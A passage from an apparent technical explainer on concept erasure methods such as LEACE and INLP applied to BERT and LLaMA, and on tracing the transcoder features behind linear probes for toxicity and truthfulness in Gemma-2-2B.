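The proof concerns widest-margin classifiers, so it does not apply directly to LEACE, but correlated features also affect LEACE. In the example, the mean difference is (4, −0.5), about 7 degrees from the gender axis, compared with 27 degrees for the SVC. It still has a profession component because profession and gender are correlated in these four texts. Balancing the examples would correct this. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE discussed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, instead preserves the covariance between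 the activations and the labels of the main task.

### What erasure shows about language models

The method of removal can change the conclusion about where a model uses a concept. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove parts of speech from the language model BERT, and *LEACE* repeated the experiment one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions to prevent this. Removal hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP removed so much else, its result is weak evidence about where BERT uses parts of speech.

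The paper then used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models and measured their error in predicting text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. An older method that ignores correlations between activations raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone, so it would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

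Even the lower figure may be too high. Knowing a word's part of speech narrows down which word it is, so removing part-of-speech information also removes some information about the word's identity. Removing a random subspace does not control for this, so a better control would remove information about labels assigned to words at random, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then used the edited activations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE makes the average activations of men and women equal overall, but they can still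 differ among nurses or surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall guarantee from one that holds within each group of the main task, in this case each profession. Fairness between male and female nurses would require the guarantee within each profession.

### The circuits behind a probe

A model can represent a concept without expressing it in the next token. For example, a model that reads a toxic quotation in a news report may continue with a harmless word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which internal features raise a probe's score and compares them with the features that raise the next token's score. The researchers replaced parts of the model with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a small number of active features. They then removed features and measured both scores. The table shows the results for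 two concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that models use separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce the output. The second and third rows are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers chose features that belonged to one group and not the other. The last row shows considerable overlap, especially for truthfulness. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features used only by the truthfulness probe hardly changed even the probe's own score. The experiment also measured only the next token, so it could have missed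 a concept's effect on later sentences.

The tracing is more useful for finding out what a probe detects. For toxicity, two first-layer features that respond to insults and swear words carried most of the signal. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects reviews. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responded to the names of cities and countries, which fits a data set containing false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". A probe that relies on such features may fail on false statements about other subjects.
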